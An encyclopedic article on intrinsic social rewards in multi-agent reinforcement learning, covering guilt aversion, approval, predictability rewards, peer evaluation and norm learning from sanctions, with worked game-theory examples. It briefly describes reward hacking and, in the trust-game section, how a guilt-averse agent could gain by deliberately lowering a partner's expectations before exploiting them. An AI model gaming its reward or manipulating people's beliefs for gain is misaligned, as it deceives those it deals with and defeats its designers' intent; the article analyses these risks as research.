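# Intrinsic social rewards: artificial agents rewarded for how others would respond to their actions

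## What an intrinsic social reward is

An intrinsic social reward is a term in an artificial agent's reward function that depends on other agents or people. It may depend on what they expect of the agent, whether they approve of its actions, how well they do compared with it, or how they change their behaviour in response. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Researchers have mostly used these terms to get groups of learning programs to cooperate in simple video games, where programs that learn only from their own game scores usually don't. Some also treat the terms as models of human motives, such as a preference for fairness or a desire for a good reputation.

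### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes something about the environment's state and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links its observations to its actions, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of the reward a "critic" because it scores the agent's behaviour without indicating what the agent should have done instead.

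The quantity the agent tries to maximize is the return, which adds up all future rewards and usually gives later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. An agent can therefore learn to give up a reward now for a larger one later. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. A rise in that estimate itself acts as a reward, so the agent can learn before the later reward arrives.

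The environment determines the states and actions, but someone has to write the reward function. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how hard it is to turn a loosely described goal into a formula. A poor formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails to do what its designers intended.

### Several learners and social dilemmas

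The standard setting for more than one agent is a Markov game. Each agent observes its own part of the state, all of them act, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. In independent learning, each agent has its own neural network and its own stream of experience. The other agents are part of its environment, and they make that environment harder to learn from because they are learning too.

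Much of the work on social rewards uses Markov games that are also social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used one such game, Clean Up, with groups of people as well as with programs. In Clean Up, five players share an orchard and a river, and each player earns one point for every apple they pick. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Cleaning the river earns nothing, and a player cannot clean and pick at the same time, so each player does best by picking apples while others clean.

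*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds two dilemmas to this one. In Commons Harvest, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that the patch can regrow. In Escape Room, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others out. In all three dilemmas, independent learners with no social term in their reward fail to cooperate.

### Extrinsic reward, intrinsic reward and the general formula

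An agent receives extrinsic reward from its environment or task, such as points for collecting apples, and computes intrinsic reward for itself. The terms come from psychology, where extrinsic motivation means doing something for a prize or a salary and intrinsic motivation means doing it for its own sake. The standard early example of intrinsic motivation is a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, in which rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that brought them no food.

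The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less clear in a machine than it sounds. Barto points out that the critic, which produces the reward, corresponds to part of an animal's nervous system, so even the reward for eating arises inside the animal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that there is no sharp computational difference between the two kinds. In their view, rewarded behaviours differ by degree, in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success.

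Researchers who work with groups of agents generally use "intrinsic motivation" more loosely, for any interpretable term that a designer adds to the reward function, as Hughes and colleagues explain. Mathematically, this is ordinary reward shaping (adding extra reward to steer learning). Calling the term "intrinsic" means interpreting it as standing for something in the agent rather than something in the world. However, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reserves "intrinsic motivation" for terms built only from other agents' extrinsic rewards, which would exclude approval and expectations.

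Nearly every proposal fits one formula:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × social term

The social term can be positive, like a bonus for approval, or negative, like a penalty for disapproval. The weight β sets how many apples a unit of approval is worth. Some researchers write the formula differently. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) put a separate weight on each part, and Yu and colleagues use a weighted average, λ × intrinsic + (1 − λ) × extrinsic. These versions are mostly equivalent, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. A given λ below 1 corresponds to β = λ/(1 − λ), so an even split corresponds to β = 1. The simple formula can express every case except an agent with no extrinsic reward.

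β is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent behaves as if the term were absent, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes additive intrinsic rewards, including those for social influence and curiosity, as brittle to tune. Jaques and colleagues gradually raised the weight on their social term over 20 million to 350 million training steps. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Hughes and colleagues, includes a sensible check, which is to compare the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards that agents earn. Its agents earned significantly less intrinsic than extrinsic reward, whether or not they could tell one another apart, so they still got most of their reward from apples and had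 not abandoned the task to pursue the social term.

### What the social term consults

Social terms differ most in the information they need about others. A simulator can give an agent any value, but an agent in the world has only what it can observe. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) require any biologically plausible social drive to work from the agent's own observations, actions and predictions, without direct access to what goes on in another's brain. An agent's model of others is the part of it that predicts what they will do, expect or feel.

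Reward terms based on others' expectations depend most heavily on such a model, because the agent can't observe expectations and has to infer them before it can compute the reward. The best-known example is guilt aversion, a preference against giving others less than one believes they expected.

Approval is different because people show it. *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, a theoretical paper about human brains, considers a traveller who dines repeatedly at a restaurant abroad without knowing the local rule on tipping. After each meal, the waitress says goodbye cheerfully or angrily. The traveller can use these reactions to build a model of what the staff expect and what each tip would lead to, then use the model to choose the best tip. This takes effort, but the traveller can adjust at once if people start to react differently. Alternatively, the traveller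 can keep a running score for each size of tip, based on the goodbyes that have followed it, and choose the tip with the highest score. This doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind, and the paper predicts that following a norm can become this kind of habit.

An artificial agent rewarded for approval needs a model of others only if the reward has to cover reactions that have not happened yet. Past feedback is enough for familiar acts in familiar places, but it is a poor guide to an act the agent has never tried, unless the agent can generalize from similar ones.

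Other terms compare the agent's reward with the rewards of those around it. An agent with inequity aversion loses reward when it receives less or more than the others, and one with a social value orientation aims for a set ratio between its own reward and theirs. A plain benevolent term makes no comparison and adds a share of the others' rewards to the agent's own. All three terms require information about the others' rewards, which the simulator supplies in most experiments. Mohamed and colleagues object that a reward is a private signal that people never see in one another and that self-driving cars from rival manufacturers, for example, would have no reason to report.

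Their substitute is a rough kind of empathy. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that prediction to another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. Agents built this way learned to cooperate in all three games. Their best versions matched agents that saw the true rewards in Escape Room and Clean Up, but in Commons Harvest using the true rewards still gave the highest total. The method works best when all agents have the same preferences, as they did in the main experiments, because each agent judges others' outcomes by its own preferences.

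Agents can also compare behaviour instead of rewards. The agents of Hughes and colleagues compare how much cleaning each player has done, which is public, so they need to tell the players apart but do not need a theory of what anyone feels.

The remaining group of rewards depends on changes in other agents' behaviour. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, for instance, is larger the more an agent's action shifts what another agent is likely to do next. Computing that shift requires either direct access to the other agent's policy, which is available only in a simulator, or a learned model that predicts the other agent's actions.

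### Approval for its own sake and approval for gain

Approval is an intrinsic social reward for an agent if it appears in the agent's reward function. An ordinary selfish agent will also learn to seek approval if approving partners share more food later, but then approval appears only in its learned value function, as a predictor of later reward. Psychologists make the same distinction between primary rewards, which are built in, and secondary rewards, which become rewarding because they regularly came before a primary one, as praise might if it always came before dinner.

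The two agents may behave identically as long as approval leads to other rewards, but they behave differently once it no longer does. Singh and colleagues recount how animal researchers used this fact to settle an argument about whether curiosity was a primary or secondary reward. A secondary reward loses its effect unless it is often paired again with the primary reward it predicts. The chance to explore kept motivating animals without any such pairing, so curiosity seemed to be primary. The same test would work on the traveller in the restaurant. Someone who tips to get better service next time has no reason to tip on the last night of the trip, while someone who tips for the cheerful goodbye still does.

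Building approval into an agent's reward raises the question of who puts it there. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that reward shaping often leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained and attributes it to an innate disposition of the agents. This is hardly an objection for an engineer, who is the source, but it has more force when the agents' owners compete. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) used simulated evolution, rather than a designer, to set the weights of the network that computes each agent's intrinsic reward. Hughes and colleagues summarize the result as showing that altruistic motivations did not evolve when selection depended only on individual rewards, but could evolve when the fitness of group members was tied together. So if each owner keeps whichever agent earns that owner the most, there is little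 reason to expect a social term in the reward to survive.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, may sound similar. People compare a model's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Yu and colleagues class this reward as extrinsic because the ratings represent the task the designers want done.

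An intrinsic social reward is added to the reward an agent gets for a task. It depends on the reactions of an audience, normally the people or agents that the agent is dealing with at the time. A network trained on human ratings could also supply this reward, since the reward is defined by the role the judgements play rather than by the machinery that produces them.

### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, with two players and one choice each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. In the version in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets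 5 and the other gets 0. A player who defects therefore gets 2 more points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 more against a defector (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call defection dominant because it is the better move whatever the other player does.

Now give an agent a social term. Suppose it predicts that others will disapprove with probability 0.8 if it defects and 0.1 if it cooperates. The small second figure allows for the odd observer who objects to anything. The agent could get these numbers from a model of others, or by counting past reactions. Its total reward is its points minus β times the predicted chance of disapproval:

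| Agent's move | Other's move | Points | Total reward | With β = 2 | With β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 − 0.1β | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 − 0.8β | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 − 0.1β | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 − 0.8β | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The expected penalty from disapproval is now 0.7β larger for defecting than for cooperating. Defecting against a defector gains the agent 1 point, so cooperating is better when 0.7β exceeds 1, or β is above about 1.43. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, which raises the threshold to about 2.86. Above that value, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. In the weighted-average form of the formula, the same threshold is a λ of about 0.74.

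When β is between the two thresholds, for example at 2, the agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. If both players have the same social term, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. A moderate concern for approval can therefore leave one player cooperating while the other defects.

A large β also has a drawback. Cooperating always gives the agent a higher total reward than defecting, so it cooperates whatever the other player does. An opponent with no social term then takes 5 points every round and leaves the agent with none.

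The threshold also depends on the gap between the two predictions. If the agent put the chance of disapproval for defecting at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the gap would shrink to 0.2 and β would have to exceed 10. If every payoff in the game were ten times larger, β would also have to be ten times larger. This is one reason a weight tuned for one game may have no effect in another.

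## Rewards for doing what others expect

The word "expect" can describe a prediction or a demand. A teacher may expect a particular pupil to cheat while expecting all pupils to be honest. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates these meanings in "The Rules We Live By", the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A descriptive expectation, which she calls "empirical", is a belief about what people will do, usually based on what they have done before. A normative expectation is a belief about what someone ought to do. She defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know about and prefer to follow if they believe that others follow it and think everyone should, though some people also need the prospect of sanctions.

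What people predict others will do can conflict with what they think others should do. In systemic corruption, an example from Bicchieri and Xiao (2008), people may predict that an official will take bribes and still think it wrong. People also form expectations about what they will receive. A lender may not care how the borrower finds the money, but counts on being repaid. The social term in an agent's reward can therefore depend on the action others predict, the payoff they count on or the conduct they think right.

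### Behaving as neighbours predict

*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewards agents for being predictable to those around them. The idea comes from zoology. Groups of animals such as marching locusts stay together without a leader because each animal predicts its neighbours and adjusts to them. In the paper's main example, several agents must cover several goals, but each agent sees only part of the area. Without coordination, two agents often head for the same goal. If an agent reliably goes where the others expect, they can leave that goal to it and look for another.

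Each agent learns a dynamics model, a small neural network f that takes the agent's current observation o and action a and predicts its next observation. Ideally, the social term for an agent would be:

social term = −(average over neighbours j of ‖o′ − fⱼ(o, a)‖)

Here o′ is what the agent observes next, fⱼ is neighbour j's model, and the double bars stand for the distance between that observation and the model's prediction. The neighbours are all the agents within view, including the agent itself. If two predictions miss by 0.2 and 0.4, the term is −0.3, and if every prediction is perfect, it is 0.

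However, an agent can't access its neighbours' networks, so it uses its own model in place of theirs and applies it only to the part of the scene that it and a neighbour can both see. In effect, it assumes that others predict the way it does.

In each round of training, the agents play some episodes and store what happened, and each agent trains its dynamics model on its own stored steps. Each agent then computes the social term for a sample of steps, adds it to the extrinsic reward and updates its policy on the total. The weight β is one divided by the number of values in an observation. Against opponents, Ma and colleagues reverse the sign of the social term, so an agent earns more when its opponents' predictions fail.

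The formula does not quite match the explanation about goals. The model receives the agent's action as an input, so the formula does not directly penalise the agent for choosing an action that would surprise its neighbours. It penalises the agent when the result of the action is hard to predict, for instance because another agent cuts across its path. Agents that avoid such situations will often be easier to predict, but avoiding them is not the same as choosing the action that others predicted.

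Ma and colleagues tested the reward on five tasks in a simple two-dimensional world and one in simulated football. They compared it with the task reward alone and with two curiosity rewards, which encourage prediction errors instead of penalizing them. The table gives the average score over five training runs, with its standard error, for the better curiosity reward and the best of three versions of ELIGN.

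| Task | Task reward only | Best curiosity reward | Best ELIGN version | What that version uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering goals | 139.1 ± 13.6 | 133.9 ± 7.7 | 155.9 ± 5.1 | The agent's own view only |
| Covering goals, mixed sizes and speeds | 284.4 ± 12.8 | 286.2 ± 10.0 | 311.7 ± 10.9 | Teammates' views |
| Hiding which landmark is the goal | 93.6 ± 8.6 | 85.3 ± 11.9 | 101.7 ± 6.3 | Teammates' views |
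| Escaping predators | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −3.6 ± 1.8 | −2.5 ± 1.7 | Opponents' views, reversed |
| Keeping opponents off a goal | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 19.5 ± 5.1 | Opponents' views, reversed |
| Football attack | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.025 ± 0.001 | Opponents' views, reversed |

Some version of ELIGN came first on every task, but most of the gains are small compared with the noise, and choosing the best of three versions for each task makes the method look better than it is. In the plain goal-covering task, the winning version ignores the neighbours, and the version that uses teammates' views scored 141.0, about the same as no social term. The agents seem to have benefited from keeping to predictable situations, whether or not anyone else was predicting them.

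The method also depends on good predictions. When Ma and colleagues added noise to the dynamics models, scores fell. With six agents of mixed sizes and speeds, a curiosity reward scored 703 and ELIGN scored 647, perhaps because agents are worse at predicting neighbours unlike themselves.

In all these tasks, teammates share one extrinsic reward, so no agent gains by acting against its team. ELIGN therefore addresses coordination, not social dilemmas. In a social dilemma such as Clean Up, an agent that always picks apples and never cleans the river is perfectly predictable, so a reward for predictability would not penalize it.

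Predictability can still be very useful when all agents want the same thing. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It uses handwritten conventions instead of learning what teammates predict. One chosen agent earns intrinsic reward for giving a hint when a teammate might unknowingly discard an irreplaceable card, and for choosing its own discards by a fixed rule. Teammates can then infer more from its actions.

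Fernando and colleagues reward nearly the opposite. If an agent's predictor has confidence p, the agent earns 1 − p when the prediction is right and pⁿ when it is wrong, so it earns most when a confident prediction fails. They wanted to know whether this kind of surprise would make agents seek each other out. Ma and colleagues expect teams to need both rewards. In a search and rescue mission, for example, curiosity would help agents search, and predictability would help them carry the injured.

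### Guilt as a penalty for disappointing others

Guilt aversion concerns what others get, rather than whether they saw an action coming. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, gave it a general definition. One player lets another down if the other ends up with less than they expected before play began:

disappointment = max(0, payoff the other expected − payoff the other got)

The maximum means that a player earns no credit for a pleasant surprise. A player is also guilty only of what they could have prevented, so the definition subtracts the smallest disappointment that any of the player's strategies would have caused:

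total reward = own payoff − θ × (disappointment − unavoidable disappointment)

The guilt sensitivity θ plays the same role as β in the general formula. If the other player expected 10 and got 4, but could have got at most 7, the disappointment is 6. Of that, 3 was unavoidable, so the guilt is 3.

Guilt-averse players act on what they believe others believe. Ordinary game theory cannot represent this, because its payoffs depend only on what happens. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use psychological game theory, where payoffs can also depend on what players believe.

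Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the version above simple guilt and contrast it with guilt from blame, in which a person dislikes being thought to have meant to let someone down. The versions differ when the injured person can't tell who did it. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and Cleo expects neither to do so. If Ann alone steals, she gains 2 and Cleo loses 2, so simple guilt stops her when θ is above 1. But Cleo sees only that the money has gone. If she thinks Ann and Bob equally likely to have taken it, Ann bears half the blame, and guilt from blame stops her only when θ is at least 2, so at a θ of 1.5 she would still steal.

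Battigalli and Dufwenberg also prove that in games without chance, players who are sensitive enough to guilt can sustain any efficient outcome as an equilibrium, provided they expect that outcome. An outcome is efficient if any other outcome would leave someone worse off.

### Learning agents with guilt aversion

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built guilt into learning agents. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe. They used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, both get 40 if they hunt stag together and 20 if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable, because neither hunter gains by switching alone, but hare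 is the safer choice if the partner's plans are in doubt.

Each agent keeps three numbers. One is p, its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate by hunting stag. Another is q, its estimate of the chance that the other gives to its own cooperation. The last is c, its confidence in its reasoning about the other. After each game it updates them:

1. It predicts what a selfish partner who believed q would do.
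2. It raises c if that prediction was right and lowers it if it was wrong.
3. It moves p towards the predicted choice, by a larger step if c is high.
4. It moves q towards what it did itself: new q = (1 − c) × old q + c × (1 if it cooperated, 0 if not).

The agent then works out the payoff the other should be expecting, φ, by averaging the other's payoff over the four possible outcomes. With p and q both at 0.5, φ is 22.5. If both hunt hare, the other gets 20, which is 2.5 less than φ, so the agent receives a penalty of 2.5θ. Unlike Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Nguyen and colleagues do not subtract unavoidable disappointment.

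The penalty can leave stag hunting as the only stable outcome. This requires an agent to prefer stag even when the other hunts hare, giving up 20 points so that the other gets 30 instead of 20. When φ is 22.5, θ must be above 20/2.5, or 8. The agents in this experiment had θ = 200, so even slightly disappointing the other agent outweighed any points they could win.

If φ is 20 or less, though, no θ is large enough, because two hare hunters then get all they expected. With these payoffs, φ is 20 or less whenever p and q are equal and no greater than one third. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents who start with such low expectations must raise them during training before guilt can have any effect.

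The agents often managed this. They reached cooperation more reliably than guilt-averse agents that never updated q, especially when both players started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues also built a version in which two agents chase a moving stag around a four-by-four grid. Agents with no social term failed to learn cooperation. Guilt aversion and inequity aversion worked about equally well when the agents started near the stag, but the guilt-averse agents learned faster when they started near the hares. On a larger map with a dangerous beast worth 300 points and treasures worth 10, adding guilt to an existing exploration method led agents to attack the beast together sooner.

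These agents had a lot of help, since they knew each other's payoffs and learned from the simulator after every game whether each player had followed a cooperative policy. An agent outside a simulator would have to judge that for itself. Cooperation is also easier in the Stag Hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

### How strong should guilt be?

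Nguyen and colleagues set θ by hand, but Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure it in people in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*. They used data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah took guilt to be the extra drop in a volunteer's happiness after a partner's bad result when the volunteer, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Their estimate of the weight was 1.118.

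They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery. Agents made the safe choice 10% of the time with a weight of 0, 15% with 0.5, 40% with 1 and 46% with 1.118. People choosing on a partner's behalf made it 48% of the time.

The close match is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, more than six times the weight, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah report that the effect was not significant and treat the number as a starting assumption. The units also don't match, since the weight came from happiness ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 but multiplies points in a game. The safe-choice rate rose steeply between 0.5 and 1, so any weight slightly above 1 would probably have come close to the human figure.

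The pair's combined score fell from 22.7 with no guilt to 18.4 with the fitted weight. Battigalli and Dufwenberg had shown why guilt can be wasteful when chance is involved. In their example, Ann can take a risk that gives Bob 12 or 0 with equal chances, or play safe and give him 5. If Bob believes she will take the risk, he expects 6 on average. Playing safe then disappoints him by 1 for certain, while the risk disappoints him by 6 half the time, or 3 on average. A guilt-averse Ann therefore plays safe, even though the risk would give Bob more on average.

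### When others report their surprise

An agent doesn't have to guess what others expected if they tell it how things turned out for them. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, have each agent forecast its own future rewards and broadcast how far events beat or missed that forecast:

surprise = reward now + γ × new forecast − old forecast

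Ignoring discounting, a peer reports −2 if it had forecast a reward of 10 but now receives 2 and forecasts another 6. The agent averages its peers' reports, keeps a running average for each of its actions in each situation, and adds that running average, weighted by β, to its reward. It has two networks, one that learns from the original reward and produces the forecasts, and another that learns from the combined reward and chooses actions. With a single network, bad evaluations early in training could spread by distorting later forecasts.

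Hostallero and colleagues started with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. The agents preferred defection at first and then switched to cooperation. By the end, the reports had made cooperating worth 2 points more than defecting, whatever the other player did. Against a cooperator, cooperating was worth 3.11 and defecting 1.11. Against a defector, cooperating was worth 0.10 and defecting −1.90.

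In a harder test, eight agents in a ring passed gems to their neighbours until each had its target number, and every transfer took a point from both sides. Selfish agents stopped letting gems through once they had enough. Agents with peer evaluation earned the highest total reward. Agents that shared their immediate rewards instead of their surprise got worse after the first quarter of training, because the point a neighbour lost in a transfer counted as harm even when the transfer would help that neighbour later. Peer evaluation uses a forecast, which takes the later benefit into account.

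In a pursuit game, the peers' reports shrank towards zero during training as their forecasts became more accurate. Hostallero and colleagues see this as a sign that the reward changes the game only as much as necessary. A peer that expects cooperation will still report a bad surprise if someone defects. The drawback is that a peer that expects bad treatment will not report it.

Hostallero and colleagues' agents depend on one another's reports. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents also receive evaluations from their neighbours, but the neighbours learn what evaluations to give. Mohamed and colleagues' agents don't exchange messages. Each agent estimates what it would have earned in another's place, and can also use its own forecasts to estimate how surprised it would have been there. One of their methods uses this second estimate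 to decide how strongly to reinforce each of the agent's own actions, without changing the reward. This method worked well for agents with a plain benevolent preference, while inequity aversion worked better as part of the reward.

### Low expectations and the trust game

The trust game shows what happens to guilt when people expect little. In the standard version, from 1995, a sender chooses how much money to give a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, typically by three, and the receiver decides how much to give back. A selfish receiver gives nothing back, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. Researchers also use the game to test language models. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures how far models repay trust, and *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in the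 then-newer GPT models. Neither paper trains models with a guilt term.

In a simpler version, another player has already trusted the agent. If the agent shares, both get 10. If it keeps the money, it gets 14 and the other player gets 0. Sharing can't disappoint the other player, who could expect 10 at most. If the other player expects E, keeping the money subtracts θE from the agent's reward as guilt, so the agent shares when 10 is more than 14 − θE, that is, when θ is above 4/E.

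| Payoff the other expects | Chance of sharing this implies | Guilt weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 7.5 | 75% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0% | No weight is enough |

So the less people expect, the more freely a guilt-averse agent can exploit them, and people who have often been cheated will expect the least.

The effect also reinforces itself. An agent with a θ of 0.6 shares if the other expects more than about 6.7. It therefore shares with a partner who initially expects 7.5, which raises that partner's expectations, but keeps the money when a partner initially expects 2, which lowers them further. The agents of Nguyen and colleagues have this loop built in, because q follows the agent's own past behaviour. An agent that keeps defecting comes to estimate that others expect it to defect, so its guilt fades.

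An agent could even gain by deliberately lowering its partner's expectations. With a θ of 1 and a partner who expects 7.5, it does best by sharing, for a reward of 10. If it first persuades the partner to expect only 2, it can keep the money for a reward of 12. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) already trains agents to influence beliefs by calculating how their actions will change what others believe over several steps, and the reward function determines whether they encourage cooperation or confusion. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition offers partial protection because it uses what the partner expected before play began, so the agent gains nothing from a discouraging remark during the game, though it can still gain from one made beforehand.

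One reply is that trust is evidence of high expectations. Suppose the other player could have kept 5 by refusing to trust the agent. A player who wants money and trusts anyway must expect to get at least 5, so a θ just above 0.8 is always enough. This is a good answer for voluntary deals, but it doesn't protect people who had no alternative.

Another option is to replace the other's belief with a fixed standard. Mehta and Shah do this by measuring the partner's shortfall from the lottery's average value, regardless of what the partner believed. With a fixed standard of 10 in the trust game, the agent shares whenever θ is above 0.4.

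The agent could also care about the other's payoff directly. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gives agents an objective that includes the other's welfare. In the trust game, adding a share α of the other's payoff makes sharing worth 10 + 10α, so the agent shares if α is above 0.4, again whatever the other expects. Confusingly, some researchers use "guilt" to mean a dislike of having more than the other, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does. Keeping the money puts the agent 14 ahead, so a weight of about 0.29 on that gap would make it share.

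Guilt aversion rightly accounts for the expectations a promise creates, which these alternatives leave out. If the agent has promised to share, the other party expects more, so keeping the money becomes worse. An agent with only a fixed standard or a plain concern for welfare would treat someone who relied on a promise the same as someone who was never promised anything.

Agents that cooperate regardless of what others expect are also easy to exploit. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) simulated populations of agents with and without guilt. Agents that acted on guilt whatever their partners' attitudes lost out to agents without guilt, unless the population's structure let the guilt-prone agents cluster together. Cooperation did best when agents acted on guilt only towards others who would do the same.

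The remaining option is to use normative expectations. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) models people as disliking breaking a norm. If the norm is to share and breaking it lowers the agent's reward by more than 4, the agent shares even with someone who expects nothing. The victim's low expectations then no longer matter, but the agent's own low expectations of other people can still matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bicchieri's norm follower likes mutual cooperation best but would rather defect than cooperate alone. Such people return to acting in their own interest once they stop believing that others follow the norm.

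An agent with this kind of reward must also learn what people think is right, and it can't simply infer that from their behaviour. Bicchieri describes a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil but all of them wear one. Each woman sees the others complying and may conclude that they approve. A program that learned the norm by watching them could make the same mistake.

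## Rewards for sharing a group's approval and disapproval

When an agent can't learn what people think is right by watching what they do, it can watch what they punish. A sanction is an act that shows approval or disapproval, from a remark to a fine. Many sanctions are public, such as a driver's honk or a diner's one-star review. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) describes an agent that learns a group's norms from these sanctions and gets a reward for punishing what the group punishes.

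They chose sanctions because, unlike rewards, agents with different owners can all observe them. Anyone nearby can hear a horn.

### Learning what the group punishes

The agents play video games in which they can zap each other with a short-range beam. An agent has an opportunity to sanction another whenever the other is in range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. All agents receive a public record of these opportunities, which includes what the agent that could fire saw just beforehand and whether it fired.

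Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and outputs a number Ψ between 0 and 1. A high Ψ means that the group tends to punish in scenes like this one, so the classifier roughly approximates the group's normative expectations. Training minimizes −log Ψ for scenes that ended in a zap and −log(1 − Ψ) for scenes that did not, which penalizes confident mistakes much more than uncertain ones.

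The social term in the agent's reward depends on its own classifier:

| Agent's action | Classifier's output | Social term |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | Ψ is 0.5 or more | +α |
| Zaps | Ψ is below 0.5 | −β |
| Does anything else | Any | 0 |

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play, and every opportunity to sanction goes into the public record.
2. Each agent trains its classifier on a sample from the record.
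3. Each agent works out the social term for its own zaps and adds it to its extrinsic reward.
4. Each agent updates its policy with A3C, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's value function had predicted.

The policy also receives the classifier's output, so an agent can tell in advance whether a zap would earn α or lose β. The agents share the record of sanctions, including the views it contains, but not their network weights or rewards.

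### Why the reward is for punishing

This agent gets no social reward for obeying a norm, and no social penalty for breaking one or letting an offender go unpunished. It obeys to avoid being zapped. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps. Ordinary extrinsic reward is therefore enough to teach agents to avoid whatever gets them zapped.

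Agents need an extra reward for punishing because punishment is itself a social dilemma. An agent that zaps a free rider loses time it could have spent eating, while everyone gains from the free rider's better behaviour. Selfish agents would therefore leave punishment to others. The extra reward makes up for the lost time, and if punishment is reliable, agents comply without being rewarded for compliance.

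The drawback is that the agent applies the norm only to other agents' conduct. If it broke the norm and no one ever found out, it would receive no penalty, because its reward doesn't depend on what others would think of it. By contrast, Approval Reward, a drive proposed by Steven Byrnes, would make even imagined approval rewarding.

### What the agents achieved

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent in two games where a group must agree on a project as well as share the work. Allelopathic Harvest has 16 agents and 384 berry sites, each red, green or blue, and agents can replant a site in another colour. Half of the agents get 2 points for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Berries of a colour grow faster when more sites have that colour, so total growth is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. Growth is one third of its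 maximum when the colours have equal shares and only 0.375 of it when the split is 50%, 25% and 25%, but 0.66 when the split is 80%, 10% and 10%. All agents therefore gain from settling on one colour, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant.

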